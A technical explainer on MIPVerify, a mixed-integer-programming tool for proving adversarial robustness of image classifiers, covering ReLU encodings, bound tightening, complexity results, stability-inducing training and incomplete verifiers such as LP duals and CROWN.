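# MIPVerify and the scaling limits of exact neural network verification

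## What MIPVerify computes and why network size matters

MIPVerify is an open-source program, written in Julia, that checks whether small changes to an input can alter a neural network's classification. For a chosen input, it either finds the closest altered version that changes the classification or proves that no alteration within a stated limit does so. Vincent Tjeng developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The main account is Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a preprint later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. Tjeng (2018) also submitted the work as a master's thesis under the same title, with Russ Tedrake as adviser.

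MIPVerify translates the verification question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has a linear objective, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver, usually Gurobi or HiGHS, then does most of the searching. The answer is exact if the solver finishes, but it often doesn't finish on large networks.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

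An image classifier computes a score for each class from an image's pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network misclassifies it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of slight vandalism that can make a self-driving car's network miss a stop sign.

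Testing a network by attacking it takes relatively little compute. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, starts from a random allowed input and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct class. If it finds an adversarial example, that proves the network is vulnerable. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that no adversarial example exists, because the attack only succeeds from starting points where these adjustments lead to one.

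Tjeng and colleagues measured how much PGD misses by comparing its results with exact answers. Their main test case was a classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD gave an adversarial error (the share of test images misclassified under some allowed change) of 4.11%, slightly below the true figure of 4.38%. On a network of the same design, trained and tested with changes of up to 0.4, PGD found 39.22% and the true figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images. Misses were most common when the nearest adversarial example was close to the permitted limit. More attempts would presumably catch some of them, but failed attacks can't prove that an image has no adversarial example within the limit.

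A proof needs a precise property. Take an input x₀ with correct label y₀, and a perturbation radius ε, the most that any single pixel may change. The network f is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every pixel i, the largest output of f(x′) is the one for y₀.

The allowed inputs form a box around x₀, called an l∞ ball. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still states the property in this form. The box contains infinitely many images, so nobody can check them one at a time.

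Verifiers for this property are either complete or incomplete. A complete verifier reasons about exactly the outputs that the network can produce from the box, and given enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier reasons about a larger, simpler set that contains all of those outputs. If the larger set contains no misclassification, the property is proved. If it does contain one, the network may be unable to produce that output, so the verifier can't decide. MIPVerify is complete. It still leaves some inputs undecided under a time limit, but unlike an incomplete verifier, it can settle more of them if the user lets it run longer.

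### Turning a neuron into linear constraints

Each unit in a typical network forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result x through a ReLU, the function y = max(x, 0). The weighted sums are linear, but each ReLU introduces an "or": either x is negative and y is 0, or x is positive and y equals x. These disjunctions make the problem hard. Albarghouthi notes that without them it is solvable in polynomial time. A MILP has no "or", but it can express one using a variable a that must be 0 or 1.

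Suppose that x is certain to lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l below zero and u above it. Tjeng and colleagues encode the ReLU with four constraints:

- y ≥ x
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ u·a

For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, the third and fourth constraints become y ≤ x + (1 − a) and y ≤ 3a. When a = 0, the fourth constraint gives y ≤ 0. Combined with y ≥ 0, this forces y = 0, and y ≥ x limits the inputs to x ≤ 0. When a = 1, the third constraint gives y ≤ x. Combined with y ≥ x, this forces y = x, and y ≥ 0 limits the inputs to x ≥ 0. Together, the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly.

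Solvers cannot handle the 0-or-1 restriction directly, so they begin by dropping it and letting a take any value from 0 to 1. The resulting problem, called the LP relaxation, is a linear program (LP), which is comparatively quick to solve. However, it allows values of y that the original constraints rule out. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but with a = 0.25 both upper constraints become y ≤ 0.75, so y can rise to 0.75. Over the whole range of x, the permitted points fill a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) gives the formula for the triangle's upper edge, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

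Suppose the bounds were looser, and x was known only to lie between −3 and 3. At x = 0 the constraints become y ≤ 3(1 − a) and y ≤ 3a, which meet at a = 0.5 and let y reach 1.5. The neuron hasn't changed, but the fictitious output has doubled. Later layers multiply such errors by their weights and add them up, until the relaxation contains "adversarial examples" that the real network could never produce, and the solver must spend time ruling them out.

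Earlier MILP encodings commonly used symmetric bounds, with the larger of −l and u as the magnitude of both. When Tjeng and colleagues put symmetric bounds back into their verifier, the average number of subproblems the solver searched per digit image rose from about 2 to about 1,279.

Bounds on a ReLU's input x help most when they determine its sign. If the upper bound u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if the lower bound l ≥ 0, the output is always x. Such a ReLU is called stable and needs no binary variable. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs might take either sign, need one to encode which of the two cases holds.

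### Progressive bound tightening

MIPVerify therefore puts effort into computing l and u before the main solve. Its fast method, interval arithmetic, takes the range of each output in the previous layer, assumes the worst combination, and adds up the contributions. Its slow method, linear programming, maximises and then minimises the neuron's input subject to the relaxed constraints of all the earlier layers.

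A small example shows the difference between interval arithmetic and linear programming. Let an input x range from −1 to 1, let two units both compute max(x, 0), and let a later ReLU unit receive the first output minus the second, plus 0.7. The true value of that sum is always 0.7. Interval arithmetic gives each output the range 0 to 1 and treats the two as independent, so it computes a range from −0.3 to 1.7 and leaves the later ReLU unstable. The linear program relaxes each of the first two ReLUs to a triangle but keeps the shared x, so their outputs can differ by at most 0.5 and the range narrows to 0.2 to 1.2. Because this range is entirely positive, the later ReLU is stable and needs no binary variable.

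Many ReLUs are stable by a wide margin, so running two linear programs for every unit would be wasteful. A ReLU whose input is certainly above 5 gets the same encoding as one whose input is certainly above 0.01, so tightening its bounds further doesn't improve the encoding. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic for every unit and run linear programs only while the sign of a unit's input remains uncertain. The first layer never needs linear programs, because pixels vary independently and interval arithmetic is already exact there. On the digit classifier, this approach cut the average time for finding bounds from 7.66 seconds to 3.44 and left the average number of subproblems unchanged.

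The same reasoning applies to the output layer. If the highest possible score for "7" is below the lowest possible score for "3", the network can never predict "7", so MIPVerify drops it from the comparison.

For the digit classifier the effect was large. The network has 4,804 ReLUs, and an average of about 121 per image remained unstable.

### Branch and bound, and the 2ⁿ problem

After the encoding is finished, the solver searches the box for an input that gives some wrong class a higher score than the right one. It uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and eliminates whole cases at a time.

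The solver first drops all the 0-or-1 restrictions and solves the resulting LP. If the LP has no solution, no adversarial example exists and the proof is done. If it has a solution in which every a is 0 or 1, that solution is a real adversarial example. Usually some a is fractional, say 0.25, and the solver branches on it, fixing a = 0 in one case and a = 1 in the other. In each case that neuron's triangle becomes a straight line, so the relaxation gets tighter. The solver then repeats this on both cases, discarding any that have no solution.

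Bunel and colleagues describe the same process as minimising a margin, the right class's score minus its rival's. For each case, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the case cannot contain a counterexample and the verifier discards it. The search ends as soon as the verifier finds an input with a negative margin. Their description also covers Reluplex, the specialised solver that Tjeng's group used as a baseline for speed.

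If the solver can't rule out any cases early, n unstable ReLUs produce 2ⁿ combinations of signs, each requiring its own linear program. Thirty unstable ReLUs produce about a billion combinations. The digit classifier's 121 produce more than 10³⁶, far too many for any computer to enumerate. Network size matters mainly because adding layers and units tends to loosen the bounds and leave more ReLUs unstable, and each additional unstable ReLU can double the work. The linear programs also get larger.

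Yet for over 95% of the test images, the solver reached an answer on the digit classifier without branching, because the bounds were tight enough for the opening stage to suffice. The worst image in the test set took 1,387 subproblems. So 2ⁿ is an upper bound, and the solver sometimes needs far fewer subproblems. Whether a better algorithm could lower that bound for every network is a question for complexity theory.

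### What NP-completeness settles

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that exact verification almost certainly cannot be done in polynomial time. They claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that always found one in polynomial time could also be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think impossible.

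The proof translates 3-SAT, the standard hard problem, into a neural network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has a form like "p or q or not r". With 0 for false and 1 for true, the network computes "not" as 1 − x and each clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which equals 1 exactly when at least one of the three terms is true. The network adds up the clause outputs, and the verifier checks whether the total can equal the number of clauses. Any fast, complete verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

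The claim was right, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs a component that forces them to be near 0 or 1, but the original component also accepted every value in between. The replacement, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had also proposed the input itself as the easily checked solution, without showing that it can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-or-off pattern of the ReLUs, since fixing the pattern leaves only a linear program. Verification therefore takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap, which is consistent with unstable ReLUs being the source of the computation time.

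Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving robustness is the complementary problem, which is in coNP. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but unless NP equals coNP, some true robustness claims have no comparably short proof.

Later work has ruled out most ways around this hardness. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any input set that contains an open region. A smaller ε therefore doesn't remove the worst case, although it usually makes a given network easier to verify.

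Having few inputs doesn't make exact verification easy either. A network with ℓ layers, at most n units in each hidden layer and d inputs divides its input space into at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and is linear on each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that enumerating these regions is essentially the best possible general method if 3-SAT requires exponential time. It also showed that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard, so a fast incomplete verifier is unlikely to be reliably close to the true maximum.

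*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that limiting width cannot by itself make verification tractable, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four units wide. Verification may be harder still in the finite-precision arithmetic that real computers use. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer found verification in this arithmetic, with properties stated at the level of bits, to be complete for PSPACE, a class at least as hard as NP.

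These theorems all concern worst-case networks, and a trained digit classifier is not built to encode a logic problem. But the hard cases do not depend on precisely set weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) analyses what happens when random noise is added to every weight of a network built from a 3-SAT formula. The gap between "safe" and "unsafe" in this construction grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The total disturbance from the noise also grows in proportion to m, but more slowly than the gap if the noise level is low enough, and the noise then changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). No exact verifier can therefore run in expected polynomial time on every noisy network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently.

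Soltanalian says explicitly that this doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. In 2017, Katz's group expected poor worst-case performance but thought performance in practice could be "quite reasonable", as it often is for logic solvers. The theorems don't rule out a verifier that is fast on the networks people actually train, but they don't establish how fast it could be.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) points out that inputs that are not robust are often the easy ones, because attacks tend to expose them quickly. Confirming that an input is robust still requires a proof. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* reports that difficult properties often cannot be verified with a reasonable amount of computation, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million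 neurons as a continuing challenge.

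## The case for a general solver and networks that suit it

Tjeng and colleagues measured how long an exact answer takes on a trained network, which the hardness theorems don't settle. They ran MIPVerify on their main digit classifier at ε = 0.1 for all 10,000 test images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The run took about ten hours on eight processors, roughly as long as training the network on a single graphics card, and left no image undecided.

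The resulting adversarial error, 4.38%, was the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier at this ε. An incomplete verifier had previously given only an upper bound of 5.82%. For the network trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the same verifier's upper bound was 62.49%, about 23 percentage points above the lower bound from PGD.

A range that wide makes it hard to compare training methods. If one network has a worse upper bound than another, it may be less robust, or the incomplete verifier may give looser bounds for it. An exact verifier rules out the second explanation. It is slow, but it doesn't need to run in real time, and because the images are independent, adding machines shortens the wait. Ten hours is a reasonable wait for a result that better attacks or tighter bounds won't change. However, these solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can make an "exact" certificate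 wrong.

All of this depends on the solver finishing. In 2017 there was good reason to doubt that a general-purpose solver would.

### Reluplex, Planet and the speed comparison

The best-known exact verifiers at the time were satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine a logical search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex, one such solver, extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU, such as an input of −2 and an output of 1. It then repeatedly repairs values that violate a bound or a ReLU, though each repair may cause another violation. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs are not enough, and according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), many problems need no splitting.

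Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Earlier specialised tools had handled perhaps 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced Planet, in which a logic solver tentatively sets each ReLU to on or off. Before each new setting, a linear program checks whether the settings so far can still lead to a counterexample. If they can't, Planet identifies the few settings that caused the conflict and records that combination so that it never tries it again. For the undecided ReLUs, it uses the same triangle relaxation as MIPVerify. Bunel and colleagues note that this relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but that Planet has no rule for choosing which ReLU to split first. Commercial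 MILP solvers have such rules built in.

Tjeng's group compared MIPVerify with Reluplex on a slightly different task, finding the nearest adversarial example that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster. The comparison covers only l∞ changes and very small MNIST networks, with two or three hidden layers of 20 units each. The Reluplex times came from a paper by Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues, not from a side-by-side run. The task also favours MIPVerify somewhat, because a MILP solver can minimise a distance directly, while a solver that answers yes or no must approximate it through repeated queries.

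Even with these caveats, the gap is probably a hundredfold or more on networks of this kind, but not on every kind. With its default settings, MIPVerify fails to answer most queries on the ACAS Xu networks even after hours of processor time. Many of those queries let the inputs vary over wide ranges, which probably leaves most of the ReLUs unstable.

### Where the speed comes from

Four earlier verifiers had also used MILP, but none had public code. Tjeng and colleagues therefore removed one feature at a time from their own program and reran verification on the digit classifier at ε = 0.1. The full program averaged 3.52 seconds per image, compared with 7.77 seconds without progressive tightening.

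MIPVerify normally computes its bounds for the small box around one image. The next test instead let every pixel take any value from 0 to 1 when computing bounds, and applied the ε limit only in the main solve. The average time rose to 57.96 seconds, excluding about an hour of one-off work on bounds that every image could share. Finding the remaining bounds took less time, but the main solve rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds.

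Symmetric bounds slowed verification the most, to an average of 4,598 seconds (about 77 minutes), and 3% of the images timed out. About 97% of that time went to finding bounds before the main solve began. Tjeng's public repository, *MIPVerify.jl*, still includes the stripped-down versions as separate branches.

Three of the four earlier MILP verifiers used symmetric bounds, and none used the restricted input range when computing bounds. Katz's group had reported that MILP encodings led to the same explosion of cases as a naive logical encoding. The ablation suggests that loose bounds caused much of this explosion and that MILP deserved a better reputation. But the ablation tested only one network, whose training had already made tight bounds easy to find.

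### Size and difficulty

The claim in the paper's abstract to verify networks with "over 100,000 ReLUs" refers to a network with 107,496. It classifies images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 8/255, MIPVerify took an average of 15.23 seconds per image and timed out on 0.31% of them.

The claim is true, but the network is a poor classifier. It misclassifies 72.93% of the unaltered test images, compared with 90% for random guessing. An image that the network already misclassifies is a counterexample without any alteration, so the solver only had to search for one on about 27% of the test set. It timed out on about 1.1% of those images, which is still low.

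The other reason for the success is that, on average, only 1,906 of the 107,496 ReLUs (under 2%) were unstable. About 96,000 others were always on, so the network was close to linear within each small box.

Verifying an MNIST network with a single hidden layer of 500 units took 20 times as long and timed out on 16.45% of images. An incomplete verifier designed alongside that network certified 372 of the images on which MIPVerify ran out of time. The table shows averages for five of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

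| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels eliminated | Mean time (s) | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on certified bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 | 0% |
| MNIST, same architecture, trained on PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 | 3.00% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, trained on certified bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 | 0.01% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 | 16.45% |
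| CIFAR-10, residual, trained on certified bounds | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.23 | 0.31% |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the difficulty of verification depends on more than network size. The two networks have the same architecture, but one takes about 39 times as long to verify as the other (the paper's "two orders of magnitude" overstates the gap). The slower network has four and a half times as many unstable ReLUs, and MIPVerify can rule out only about three of its ten labels in advance, compared with between six and seven for the faster one.

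The difference comes from training. The fast network was trained to minimise an upper bound on its worst-case error, computed from a relaxation. Unstable ReLUs are the main cause of looseness in such a relaxation, so lowering the bound tends to remove them. The slow network was trained on PGD attacks, which does less to remove them. It also classifies unaltered digits more accurately, with an error of 0.96% against the fast network's 1.89%.

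However, the number of unstable ReLUs is only a rough guide to solve time. The 500-unit network and the large convolutional network have about 300 each, but the 500-unit network takes nearly seven times as long to solve. The CIFAR-10 network has six times as many as either and takes less time than both. The number of labels MIPVerify could eliminate explains some of this. It could eliminate none on the 500-unit network, so the solver had to consider every rival class.

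The number of binary variables doesn't fully explain solve times. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found that some solves took a long time even with few binary variables, and left the reason as an open question. The work also varies between images more than averages show. On the slow convolutional network, at least half the images needed no branching, while the hardest 1% needed more than 20,000 subproblems each.

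### Improving the solver's side

If difficulty depends on the relaxation as well as on size, a tighter relaxation should help without changing the network. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues showed in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) that the standard encoding's relaxation can be tightened. The triangle is as tight as possible for a ReLU whose input is a single number x, but x is a weighted sum of other values, and the triangle ignores which values produced it.

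For example, a unit might compute max(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, 0), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints with a = 0.5 allow an output of up to 0.25. The unit's true output y always satisfies the extra constraint y ≤ 0.5x₂, and adding this constraint to the relaxation forces y to 0 at this point.

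A unit with n inputs has up to 2ⁿ constraints of this sort, too many to write out. Anderson and colleagues start from the standard encoding and add a constraint only when the solver's current solution violates it. Finding the most violated constraint is fast, taking time proportional to n.

They tested the method on a small MNIST network with 692 ReLUs, using 100 pairs of an image and a wrong class, with a limit of 30 minutes per pair. The geometric mean time fell from 1,233 seconds with the standard encoding to 174 with the added constraints. The standard encoding did not finish on 79 of the 100 pairs.

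They then trained a second network of the same design with L1 regularisation, which penalises the total absolute size of the weights and so pushes many of them towards zero. On this network, the average solve time was 435 seconds with the standard encoding and 9 seconds with the added constraints, and every case with the added constraints took less than two minutes. Only 4% of the weights became zero, but the share of provably stable ReLUs rose from 27.8% to 73.1%, which probably accounts for more of the gain. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) later extended the approach to quantised networks, whose units can output only a few fixed values, and also reduced exact solve times.

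Verification time also depends on the solver. Tjeng and colleagues averaged 3.52 seconds per digit with the commercial solver Gurobi, against 18.92 with the open-source Cbc and 35.78 with GLPK, which timed out on almost 4% of images. Tuning a solver's settings can also help, although settings that speed up one image may stall on the next. It is more reliable to run several differently tuned copies in parallel and stop when one finishes.

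### Training networks that are easier to verify

Anderson's fastest results also required a change to the network, and Tjeng's group had already found that even a crude change could help a lot. Many weights in the troublesome 500-unit network were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to exactly zero, then scaled up the rest to compensate. Timeouts fell from 16.45% of images to 3.23%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

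Zeroing 90% of the first layer cut timeouts to 0.79%, but it probably made the network less robust. The share of images with a known adversarial example rose from 14.36% to 17.97%. Some of that increase may reflect the solver finishing more often, but the proven upper limit on adversarial error also rose slightly between the 80% and 90% versions, even though fewer images timed out.

Xiao and colleagues built the idea into training. They began with an MNIST network trained on attacks at ε = 0.1 and added one measure at a time:

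| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Unstable ReLUs | Images proved robust | Mean solve time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks only | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 |
| + L1 regularisation | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 21.99 |
| + removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 11.71 |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 6.43 |
| + ReLU-stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 0.49 |

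The first row covers 100 images with an hour allowed for each, because the full test would have taken too long. The other rows cover all 10,000 images with a two-minute limit. Removing tiny weights nearly halved the solve time but left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged, so sparsity also helps by itself, by making the linear programs smaller.

The last row adds a penalty designed to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. For a stable ReLU, the product u·l of its two bounds is positive. Training follows gradients, and a sign test has no useful gradient, so Xiao and colleagues used a smooth substitute, −tanh(1 + u·l). The penalty is about 0.96 for l = −1 and u = 3, and about −1 for l = 1 and u = 3, so minimizing it pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which needs little enough computation to repeat throughout training. It identifies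 every unstable ReLU but also counts some stable ones as unstable.

The penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST, depending on ε, but those figures cover only the main solve. At ε = 0.1, building the problem took another 9.61 seconds per image without the penalty and 4.98 seconds with it. Including that time reduces the speed-up from about 13 times to about 3.

### Changing the network to suit the verifier

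One objection to these methods is that they make the problem easier by replacing the network. Xiao and colleagues respond partly by pointing out that many incomplete verifiers depend on training even more heavily. When another group applied its incomplete verifier to a network trained for a rival method, it could prove fewer than 10% of images robust, and the rival verifier did equally badly on a network trained for the first. With an exact verifier, training affects how long the answer takes but not whether it is correct. The certificate also applies to the network that people will actually use, so nothing is lost if that network is as good as the one it replaced.

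On MNIST, the stability penalty reduced accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%.

The new network may not be more robust than the old one. Proofs and attacks together place the original's true robustness between 7.09% and 31.28%, and the replacement's between 20.27% and 22.74%. Training for stability made robustness easier to measure, but may have lowered it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST one.

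Larger networks also remain harder to verify. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a larger network trained with the penalty withstood attacks on 93.25% of images, compared with 92.05% for the smaller one. But the verifier could prove only 59.60% of the larger network's images robust within two minutes, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network.

The benefit can also be specific to the ε used in training. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable ReLUs in their fast digit classifier, trained for ε = 0.1, rose sharply as soon as ε passed 0.102. Someone who later wants a guarantee at 0.15 could face a much harder problem or have to retrain the network. An auditor who receives a finished network usually can't retrain it, and so can use only the improvements on the solver's side.

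## The case for weaker guarantees on larger networks

If retraining isn't an option and the exact solver still doesn't finish, a user can use a method with a weaker guarantee. An incomplete verifier leaves some robust inputs undecided, but its proofs are as sound as MIPVerify's. A statistical certificate gives an even weaker guarantee, because it has a small chance of being wrong. Both can handle networks on which branch and bound would take too long to be practical.

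### Linear programs and their duals

The simplest way to weaken the guarantee is to stop MIPVerify's search after its first LP relaxation. If the smallest margin in that relaxation is zero or negative, the verifier returns "unknown" instead of branching.

Even this is slow on a large network, because computing tight bounds for the ReLU triangles requires solving many more linear programs. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter avoided solving them by using duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual problem, and any permitted choice of the dual's variables gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, though a poor choice gives a loose one. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes Wong and Kolter's method as setting these variables by a fixed rule in one backward pass through the network. The pass is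 fast enough to repeat during training, and training on this bound produced the digit classifier that MIPVerify finished checking in ten hours.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how loose the bounds from incomplete verifiers are on small MNIST networks. For 100 images, they computed the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example in a chosen wrong class and compared it with the lower bounds from four incomplete verifiers. For l∞ changes, the best certified bound averaged less than half the true distance. At that ratio, a network that withstands every change up to 0.1 would get a certificate only up to about 0.05. The gap was wider for deeper networks.

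### The relaxation barrier

Fast verifiers might lose this much because they solve the relaxation only approximately, or because the relaxation itself is too loose. To separate these two causes, Salman's group first proved that no LP-based verifier of the time, primal or dual, could do better than an exact solution of the relaxation that gives each ReLU its own triangle and uses the tightest bounds those triangles allow.

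They then computed that solution on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. For comparison, they ran Wong and Kolter's fast method and MIPVerify, allowing MIPVerify an hour per image. The table gives adversarial error for three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs.

| Training | ε | MIPVerify (proven range) | Upper bound, tightest LP relaxation | Upper bound, Wong and Kolter |
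|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first two networks, solving the relaxation optimally improved the bound by about ten percentage points but left most of the gap. MIPVerify ran out of time on many images, yet it still proved a much better upper bound than the tightest relaxation. These results give little reason to abandon exact search on networks this small. On the third network, the relaxation came within three percentage points of the true value, but Wong and Kolter's method came almost as close with far less computation.

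Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest ε they could certify for ten MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST networks with ordinary or attack-based training, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Ten images per dataset is a small sample, and some of the gap reflects PGD missing closer adversarial examples, but the exact distances from MIPVerify suggest that the relaxation accounts for much of it.

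They called this ceiling the convex relaxation barrier. It matters less to someone who controls how the network is trained. Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds than the triangle relaxation, but Sven Gowal and colleagues used it to train networks with the best certified accuracy at the time.

### Relaxing neurons together

The barrier applies to verifiers that relax each ReLU as a function of its own input alone. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a small example of the precision this loses. A network can compute the larger of two inputs as x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed 1. The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU's output to reach 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Adding x₂ gives 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5, which is 1.5 when both inputs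 are 1. A relaxation that also includes the neighbouring unit, which carries x₂, can add the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂. This lowers the bound on the network's output to 1, the true maximum.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier while still treating one ReLU at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, much as Anderson's group had done for MILP. Its fast algorithm outperformed the best verifier possible within the barrier. Multi-neuron relaxations go further and constrain the outputs of several ReLUs jointly.

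These relaxations still can't replace exact search. Suppose the first part of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). A convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so any convex relaxation of the first part must include (1, 1). If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the relaxation allows an output of 0. The true minimum in Mao and colleagues' example is 1, and scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. They proved that such failures exist for some networks even when the relaxation handles any fixed fraction of the layers jointly, short of all of them. A complete verifier has to do something more, such as splitting the problem into cases.

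Joint constraints also take a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use a family with 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations for d neurons, which is 4 for two neurons and 72 for four. They therefore generate joint constraints for only two or three neurons in one layer, chosen with a rule adapted from branch and bound. They added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier, to compute its initial bounds. With this method, Marabou solved 301 of 344 robustness queries on small MNIST networks, with just under four hours allowed for each. It solved 202 with single-neuron bounds and 94 with joint constraints on nearly every neuron. Constraining nearly every neuron jointly worked best on one of the six networks, but on the others the extra precision usually wasn't worth the time.

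### CROWN

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, loosens the triangle relaxation to avoid solving linear programs. The triangle has two lower edges, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. CROWN keeps the upper edge but replaces the lower two with a single line, y ≥ αx, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. With one line above each ReLU and one below, the verifier can bound the network by substitution.

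To find a lower bound on a quantity later in the network, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the ReLUs' inputs, which are weighted sums of outputs from the layer before. The verifier repeats the substitution until the expression depends only on the pixels. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) point out in *When to Trust AI* that the last step, minimizing this expression over the box around x₀, has a closed-form solution. If the expression is A·x + b, its minimum is A·x₀ + b minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of A's entries.

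Take the earlier example of two identical units, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and a later unit receives y₁ − y₂ + 0.7. Each ReLU's upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, and with α = 0.5 its lower line is 0.5x. For the lower bound, y₁ becomes 0.5x and y₂ becomes 0.5x + 0.5, so the expression is

0.5x − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.7 = 0.2.

Swapping the lines gives an upper bound of 1.2, so the range is the same one that linear programming found.

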